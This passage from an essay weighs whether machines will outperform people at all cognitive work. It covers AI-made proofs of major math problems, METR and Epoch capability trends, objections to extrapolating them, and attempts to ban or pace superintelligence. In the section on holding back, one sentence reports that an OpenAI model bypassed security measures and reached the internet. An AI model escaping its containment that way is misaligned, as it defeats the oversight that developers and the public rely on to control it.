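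Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the proof's strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who built blowups by combining infinitely many layers of smooth flow but could not keep the combined force smooth. OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents, which found a proof 88 hours after the effort began. One of its researchers estimated that the computing cost several million dollars.

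Many experts had been thinking of a fluid with no outside force, so Scientific American described the problem as solved as written but not as they imagined it. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) noted that A and B were still open in September. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming blowup without any force. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, and nobody outside the team had reported confirming it.

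### What others have checked

Much of the confidence in these results comes from Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that software can check step by step. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people still have to check that this is the statement they meant to prove.

That same day, Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis is about where the zeta function equals zero, and it implies that a standard formula for the number of primes below x is never wrong by much more than √x. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, but checking it was unusually easy because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two independent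 tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities had certified it by the next day. A physics student has claimed to find a flaw, but Singal reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that experts think the proof has held up.

OpenAI also published an ordinary written proof for Navier–Stokes, which Lean cannot check. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why this matters. They gave a chatbot a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, based on the incorrect factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot returned a valid proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which Lean accepted even though the original argument was wrong. The researchers found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. For example,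 one estimate in OpenAI's paper needs four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean result needs five. They do not claim that the paper is mistaken, and Hansen told Hindustan Times that he thinks the Lean code does solve the problem (*OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*).

In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported the first withdrawals. A sign error had invalidated one argument and two papers that built on it. OpenAI revised another fourteen manuscripts, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty in his own field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

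The table shows how far checking had progressed by early December 2026. It includes OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium Problem about this theory has two parts, and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the claim covers only the first part, that the theory is mathematically sound.

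| Result | Checks so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a smooth force | Lean accepts the formal proof | Confirmation of the written proof |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | None reported from outside the team | The numerical certificate |
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean and Mathlib communities certify statement and proof | A full account that people can follow |
| Yang–Mills theory is sound | Five physicists chosen by OpenAI matched the Lean statement to the problem | The 1,147-page written proof, and the problem's second part |
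| The 722 manuscripts | About 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs | Checks on the rest |

The Clay Institute has not awarded a Millennium Prize for the AI solution that OpenAI claims. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*.

These results bring machines close to dominance at one task, proving a precisely stated theorem. The best mathematicians had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, which is a harder test than giving a large team ten years. But Alpöge chose the approach, though he wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me". Mathematicians are also studying a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, so people may have been about to prove the hypothesis themselves. OpenAI has not published the problems its model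 failed to solve, which number in the thousands according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Without them, nobody can calculate the model's success rate or compare it with that of a group of experts.

Mathematicians also choose questions and explain why answers are true. Several suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of the questions in the manuscripts, because the questions were so specific. Machines are further behind at explaining. Alpöge admitted that his summary of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense", and James Maynard of Oxford said that mathematicians had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true.

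### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is easier to make computers play draughts or pass intelligence tests at an adult's level than to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so we do them without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is recent and our brains are poorly adapted to it, so machines should overtake us there first.

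Arithmetic, chess and proofs fit this pattern well, but recognising objects in photographs does not. Sight is one of our oldest abilities, yet machines became good at it years before they could do research mathematics. Puzzles that are easy for people are a weaker exception than they used to be. Newman's main example in February 2025 was ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. He could usually see the key idea in seconds, while OpenAI's best result cost about $2,900 per puzzle. A year or so later, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 98 per cent at 52 cents each, a result verified by the ARC Prize Foundation.

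Newman also listed raising a child, running a company, managing a large project and learning on the job as things AI could not do. Most people find at least some of these more natural than proving theorems, and no one has shown machines outperforming people at them. Understanding AI suggests that AI systems might eventually solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding.

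The paradox holds up best for physical skill, which the claim about cognitive tasks leaves out, making the claim easier to defend than it may look. But a person operating a robot arm by remote control can often do chores that no program can do with the same arm, so much of the difficulty in folding laundry is in working out what to do with the cloth. If we counted this as information processing, some of the tasks on which machines are furthest from overtaking people would be cognitive.

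### What these tasks have in common

Chess, Go and formal proof have exact goals. Programs can practise them easily, by playing millions of games or trying thousands of arguments, and a computer can tell at once whether an attempt succeeded. Company strategy has none of these advantages. A company's owners may disagree about the goal, nobody can repeat a year to test a different strategy, and a good result may be due to luck.

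These features seem to help machines overtake people sooner, but not all of them are necessary. AI systems have outperformed expert persuaders and roughly matched the best forecasters, though results in persuasion and forecasting can't be checked both instantly and reliably. The tasks on which machines have already overtaken people also suggest that machines don't tend to stall near human level. Chess programs passed the world champion and kept improving for decades. This supports the premise that better-than-human performance is possible on many tasks, but it doesn't show how people would train a machine for work where good and bad results look alike for years.

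Sometimes people can give a field the features it lacks. Computers could not check most research mathematics until volunteers spent years writing definitions and theorems into Mathlib. Doing this for a doctor's choice of treatment would be much harder, because whether a drug works depends on facts about bodies that nobody can derive from axioms.

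## Objections to projecting recent progress forward

Machines have so far overtaken people on a small part of all mental work. People who expect them to do the same for the rest soon usually rely on the trend argument, which extends measurements of recent progress into the future. Progress has been fast, but critics question what the measurements mean and how long the progress can last.

### Three measures of progress

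METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, an approach it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals to do over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. AI systems then get six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to show how a system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, which we can write as

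p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a person takes, β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as t increases, and h is the system's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a system with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task in well under two hours when it succeeds.

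The first five figures in this table come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026). METR added the last system in May 2026.

| System | Released or tested | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
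| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Several later estimates are close to four months. METR considers its figures above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that are hard enough.

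Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but AI systems are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

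The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each system's ability together, much as an examiner can compare students who sat different papers if enough of them sat more than one. Epoch scores GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80 per cent success. By that rule, the time horizon has doubled every 4.3 months, which agrees well with the recent estimates from METR's tasks.

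ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something unfamiliar. It consists of small interactive environments, like simple video games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best system scored 0.5 per cent. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two scores for Astra from the same day: 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model remembers. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other systems.

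Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence involves tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. If 30,000 people each work 2,000 hours a year, the project takes 600 million hours, which is about 25 doublings from 16 hours. Machines would be able to handle tasks of that length in about eight and a half years at one doubling every four months, or in nearly 15 years at one every seven months. This is only a crude illustration, because METR doesn't treat work as one long task if people could easily divide it up, and a project of that size would contain a lot of such work.

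Progress could also speed up if AI systems help with AI research. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

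### Earlier forecasts failed

Many people have predicted when machines would match us, and many of their dates have passed. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky disputed the quotation. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

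Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, which was the most common answer. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like predictions that had already failed. If people say "about twenty years" in every decade, we can learn very little from their predictions about when it will happen.

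Sceptics have also made bad predictions. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, but it took 19. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", could learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly.

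Even people who follow the trends closely have recently underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50 per cent time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this forecast already felt much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours within weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected AI to speed up Anthropic's research substantially, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

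These failures are a good reason to distrust any predicted date, including those from the trend argument. That argument has an advantage over Simon's forecast because it starts from repeated measurements, but nobody has yet seen how such measurements change over several decades.

The failures matter much less for a claim without a deadline. In 1957 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. One did beat the champion, but 30 years later than they predicted. The early optimism is still weak evidence against the premise that people can find a working design, because experts badly underestimated how hard the search was.

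### Growth curves bend

No quantity in a finite world grows exponentially forever, so the trend has to slow down eventually. The difficulty is that the early part of a levelling curve looks exponential. Suppose that an ability starts at 1 and at first doubles every period. An S-shaped logistic curve with a ceiling L is

y = L / (1 + (L − 1) × 2^(−t)),

where t is the number of periods. The table compares pure doubling with two such curves.

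| Periods | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 512,000 |

After six periods, the curve that will level off at 1,000 is only 6 per cent below the exponential. METR's measurements are far too imprecise to detect that difference. Its 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours, a factor of more than 12. Even after ten periods, when growth on the lower curve has slowed a great deal, the two curves differ only by a factor of two.

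METR says it fits an exponential because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small changes in early data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a reasonable way to summarise the past. But because early data give such unstable estimates of the ceiling, a good exponential fit can't show that the ceiling is far away.

We can better guess when progress will slow by looking at what drives it. Genewein and colleagues get their tenfold annual growth in effective computing power by multiplying three factors. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending grows about 2.5 times, and programs need about a third as much computation for the same result. Spending growth looks the least sustainable of the three. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest about $760 billion this year. If that grew 2.5 times a year, it would reach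 about $186 trillion in six years, which is more than the world produces in a year.

If spending stopped growing but the other two factors kept growing, effective computing power would still increase by a factor of 4.5 each year. A thousandfold increase would then take about 4.6 years instead of three. So the end of the investment boom would slow growth considerably but not stop it, unless the other factors also depend on the boom. They may well, because the same companies pay for much of the research.

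Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that could slow progress. Six are technical or economic, and the seventh, deliberate slowdown, depends on what people choose to do.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training needs more good text than people write | Simulations, practice and data that AI systems produce |
| Money and resources | Investment, chips and electricity can't keep growing so fast | Income from AI and more efficient machines |
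| Neural networks | Large networks trained on existing data may not be enough | Additions to the method, or a new one |
| Harder research | Researchers make the easy discoveries first | AI systems that do research |
| Abstraction | Systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones | Learning from experiments, or many systems working together |
| Evaluation | Nobody knows how to score general ability far above ours | Tests made by AI systems, or open problems in science |

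They think it is too early to say which of these would stop progress and which would only slow it. On the growing difficulty of research, they cite an estimate that improving computer chips at the historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years and costs a lot, but if AI systems could do the work, tenfold annual growth in effective computing power would provide 18 times as many AI researchers in a little over a year. This would speed up only the thinking, because experiments would still take time to run.

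To illustrate the abstraction problem, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern AI model trained on as much text as today's, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus. That is plausible, but no individual person in 1600 could have done it either. It took people centuries of experiments and arguments, so the fair comparison is between humanity and many such models that could run experiments and build on each other's results.

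A plateau would disprove the long-run claim only if it were permanent and below human level. Shortages of data and power don't suggest such a plateau, because the human brain learns from far fewer words than language models do and runs on about 20 watts. These shortages are therefore limits of current methods, though they could delay machine superiority by decades if nobody finds better methods.

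### What the scores measure

A rising test score shows rising ability only if the test measures that ability. METR usually uses a 50 per cent success rate as its bar, which is low for most jobs. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the main problem with current AI is unreliability, which a graph of 50 per cent success doesn't measure. He adds that real software engineers may oversee projects that take months or years.

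The horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Putting both figures into the formula for the curve gives a β of about 0.58, which would make the horizon just under two minutes at 95 per cent success and about seven seconds at 99 per cent. These last two figures are extrapolations, and METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure such high reliability. It expects the horizon at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates.

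The tasks are also tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that a computer has to be able to score every task, that no task involves other people or AI systems, and that mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. He also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. These professionals generally know nothing about a project before they start, and METR acknowledges that someone familiar with the work would often be faster.

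If the estimates of how long each task takes people were all ten times too long, the time horizons would be ten times too long as well, but the doubling time would not change. The trend would reach any given horizon about 13 months later (3.3 doublings at four months each). A constant error in the human times therefore makes little difference to the long-run claim. A growing gap between tests and real work would matter more.

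Naam calculates that AI systems succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than those estimates would predict.

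OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), one of the sources Naam uses, gives a more mixed picture at lower success rates. In March, AI agents succeeded on an estimated 23 per cent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they succeeded on 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours. The length of task they could do at a given success rate more than doubled in about seven months. These are the company's own estimates, and its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. But the figures suggest that progress on real work is at least roughly as fast as METR's original trend, even if the systems are much less capable than the benchmark implies.

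AI systems may also have seen the answers to the tests used to measure them. SWE-bench Verified tests whether they can fix 500 real bugs in published software. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 after auditing 138 problems that a strong model often failed. Landgrebe and Smith recount that the auditors found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of those problems, including tests that rejected correct solutions. The auditors also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

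Memorised solutions inflate a system's score, while bad tests lower it. If the tests for all 82 flawed problems rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 84 per cent.

Leading systems at first scored about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that includes some unpublished software, while similar systems scored over 70 per cent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the new problems are longer and harder, so memorisation explains only part of the gap. They also cite a study in which researchers hid wrong options in multiple-choice questions from view, and some commercial models could guess them. It is hard to see how a model could do this without having been trained on the test.

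Developers can also raise a score without improving much else. Landgrebe and Smith connect this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. Chatbot Arena, for example, ranks systems by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. If ten equally good versions have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of the ten will score about 15 points too high on average.

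Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the software around a model can affect its results. In June 2026 METR published time-horizon figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but described them as not robust, so they are poor evidence about whether the trend in time horizons had continued.

Faulty benchmarks make it hard to know how capable present systems are, and so how far they still have to go. But they can't account for all the progress, because AI systems have also done well at tasks where they could not have memorised the answers, such as forecasting elections and finding proofs that mathematicians had not yet found. Nor do faulty benchmarks affect the in-principle argument, which doesn't use benchmark scores.

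### Where feedback is slow

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times) that intelligence is most powerful where feedback is fast and clear. Mathematics, coding and weather forecasting have plenty of data and definite right answers, but curing cancer doesn't, because experiments on living bodies take years. He expects AI's gains to shrink as it moves from problems like coding to problems like curing cancer.

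His best example is the race to build an aeroplane in 1903. Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aeroplane fell into the Potomac because a design that worked in small models failed at full size. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and built an aeroplane that its pilot could keep correcting in flight.

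Mukunda also mentions Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes in which only some of the steps get faster. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose that thinking takes three of the ten years needed to develop a drug, and trials take the other seven. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster makes the whole process only about 1.4 times faster, so the drug still takes about seven years.

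There is some recent evidence for his view. In METR's November update, AI systems designed new tests for AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But OpenAI's figures fit the pattern less well. Its agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run its models. Developers can usually test such code quickly, so easy checking is evidently not enough for a high success rate.

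Slow feedback also limits people, and the claim of dominance is only that machines will outperform them. A team of human researchers has to wait seven years for the same trials. A machine that chose better drugs to test would outperform the team even if it was hardly any faster overall. Mukunda accepts that intelligence might improve the success rate, but says it can't avoid the wait.

His argument is stronger as an objection to current training methods, which often need thousands of attempts with clear results. That makes it harder to train a program to run a company. Still, some people become good at it after only a few attempts, so slow feedback doesn't make the skill impossible to learn. Where feedback is too rare for anyone to learn from, people are probably not very good at the task either, so machines would not have to be very good to outperform them.

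He also points out that Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium took 80 per cent. This supports his claim that thinking alone doesn't give anyone power over the world, but it doesn't show that people would do the thinking better than machines.

### Whether language models are the wrong method

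Much of the recent progress comes from large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. If the limit of this method is low, the trend will stop when developers reach it.

LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that such models are bound to go wrong in long answers. If each piece of text has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, the chance that an answer of n pieces is correct is

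(1 − e)ⁿ.

This chance shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer, as with the long chains of reasoning described earlier. The mathematics is right, but the assumption that a model can't recover from a mistake seems wrong. Current systems can notice mistakes, run a program to check a result and start again. AI systems could hardly have converted the 500,000-line program that Genewein and colleagues mention if they couldn't correct their mistakes along the way.

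Marcus thinks much of the recent improvement comes from combining language models with tools that follow exact rules, such as programs that run code or check proofs. In his view, this vindicates the combination but doesn't show that developers can keep improving language models just by making them larger. He may well be right, but if so, progress already depends on more than the method he criticises, and a limit on language models alone would not necessarily stop it.

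In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares working with current AI to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is always the first day on the job, because the systems can't keep learning from experience as people do. Genewein and colleagues describe this kind of learning as an open problem that many researchers are trying to solve within the present method. They think the method may develop smoothly as researchers add to it, although some faults may require major changes.

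The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI can create superintelligence. He writes that nobody knows how to build it or whether it is possible, and that many key innovations are missing. He dismisses the idea that language models will invent those innovations as an old science-fiction theme. But he doesn't explain which innovations are missing or why AI systems could not help find them, and he wrote before METR published its estimate that such systems were already speeding up Anthropic's research.

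Newport also stresses that AI includes more than language models, which have little to do with programs that play games, predict protein structures or drive cars. He uses this to argue that slowing down two companies would not stop AI research, but it also limits what his objection can show. If language models turn out to be a dead end, researchers can try other methods. Machines would then outperform people later, perhaps much later, and the companies now investing in language models could lose a lot of money.

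### From a trend to every task

Even if all the objections failed, the trend argument alone could not show that machines will outperform people at all cognitive tasks, because the measurements cover only tasks that somebody can score. METR has found similar exponential trends in several fields besides software, but expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

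We can't infer from progress in software how fast other fields are improving. Suppose the horizon in some field is a thousand times shorter than in software, which puts it about ten doublings behind. If it doubles as fast as software's, it will reach software's present level in a little over three years. If it doubles every two years, that will take 20 years, and if it isn't growing, it will never reach that level.

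The Epoch index has a similar limitation. It is a scale for comparing AI systems, and nobody knows what score would correspond to outperforming large groups of experts at virtually everything.

For tasks that nobody can yet score, the case has to rest on the in-principle argument. Brains can do these tasks and seem to do nothing that a computer can't, so machines should be able to do them too. The trend supports the separate premise that people can find a design that works, because people have found better designs year after year. It provides less support for tasks at which the systems have not started to succeed. When METR's researchers find none of the AI-designed tests useful, for example, they have no growth rate to extrapolate.

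## Whether the machines would be built and given the work

Even with a working design, machines won't outperform people unless someone pays to build them, and whether anyone does depends mostly on money and law. If the machines are built, human experts could still stay in work, even though the machines were better at everything, because people might choose to keep some of the thinking for themselves. That choice would depend mostly on what people want from each other.

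### The reward for building them

Superhuman machines would by definition do most human work better or more cheaply. AI Impacts argues that their economic value should be at least on the scale of the global labour market, unless they were only slightly better than people. Workers worldwide earn more than $50 trillion a year, so a developer that captured 1 per cent of that would take in over $500 billion.

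A large benefit to the world gives people a reason to pay for it only if they can keep some of it. AI Impacts expects developers to keep a substantial part, as companies do with other commercial software. That may be too optimistic, because Genewein and colleagues expect machine cognitive work to become a commodity with interchangeable suppliers, which would push prices down towards costs. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. If it kept falling fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Developers might then keep little of the value, but what they lost would go to their customers. Customers would have more reason to use the machines, even if developers had less reason to design better ones.

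Genewein and colleagues add that any tasks still requiring people would become bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them. If machines did nine of the ten steps in a tax audit for almost nothing, nearly all the remaining cost would come from the tenth, making it the most profitable step to automate next.

### Attempts to hold back

People could still decide that the reward is not worth the risk. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Over 50,000 people had signed the statement when AI Safety Newsletter reported on it.

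In September, American lawmakers introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process was running, and offenders could face up to 20 years in prison (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November. Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, but President Trump can veto a bill, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence.

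Many people who build these systems have asked for something weaker. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. They argued that the world currently lacks the "technical and governance tools" to do so (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The letter does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

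Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed some of their AI work in 2026. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined what it could do. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them bypassed security measures and reached the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. In November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It also said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones.

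These delays show that governments and companies can hold back particular systems for weeks. They were not meant to hold back the whole field for good, and they are poor evidence that anyone could. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants laws to slow it down. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check when training was due to start, and that the company kept releasing new products in the meantime. It concedes that Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, also disclosed a delay.

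OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. The company writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But it wants the limits to change as safety techniques improve, and they would still let machines exceed people by some margin, so machines could dominate cognitive work without breaking them.

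### What a permanent ban would need

A ban would first have to overcome competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whether or not the other stops, so both continue even though both would prefer to stop together. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stopped alone for a year would probably lose its lead.

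An agreement would therefore have to cover every country able to build the machines, and inspectors would have to catch cheats. If a cheat gains G and inspectors catch a fraction q of cheats, a fine has to exceed G/q to make cheating unprofitable on average. For a gain of $500 billion and a one in ten chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $5 trillion. Governments could hardly collect that from a company, so they would need much better inspection or penalties other than fines. Prison might deter a company's managers, but not a government that was cheating.

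Inspectors could begin by watching large data centres, which are hard to hide. But the computation needed for a given result currently falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for ten years, a result that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁰, which a single B200 chip could do in about a day at its rated speed. Superintelligence might need far more computation than this, and the savings can't continue forever. A ban on research would also slow them. Still, legislators would have to keep lowering any computation threshold, and inspectors might eventually have to monitor much smaller computers.

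Earlier bans on technologies have had mixed results. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. However, few people would gain much from cloning a baby. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a large secret programme to develop them. Superintelligence would offer both profit and military power, so it seems closer to biological weapons than to human cloning.

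A ban also has to last. If it had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, it would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving for 500 years. A temporary ban therefore does little to refute a claim that has no deadline. But the yearly chance of failure could fall. If it started at 1 per cent and fell by a fiftieth of its value each year, the ban would have about a 61 per cent chance of lasting forever. Supporters of a permanent ban therefore need it to become more secure over time, perhaps because inspection improves or because people stop wanting the machines. Falling computing costs would make that harder.

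A collapse of civilisation would also prevent the machines from being built, but only if people never recovered enough to resume the work. The long-run claim assumes that civilisation survives, so even a permanent collapse would not count against it. A permanent ban on AI alone, while other technology continued to develop, would make the claim false. Such a ban seems possible but difficult, and nothing that governments or companies did in 2026 comes close to it.

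### Comparative advantage

There are four arguments that people would still do some of the thinking if the machines were built. Comparative advantage and a preference for human work could keep people employed even if machines were better at every task. A third argument, based on human groups and bodies, is that machines would not be better at every task. The fourth, about people with tools, is that the comparison between people and machines is flawed because a person could use the best machine too.

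Comparative advantage is the principle that each worker should do the task for which they give up the least other output. Suppose a machine and a person can each spend an hour on research or on giving advice.

| | Research in an hour | Advice in an hour | Research given up per unit of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 units | 50 units | 2 units |
| Person | 1 unit | 2 units | 0.5 units |

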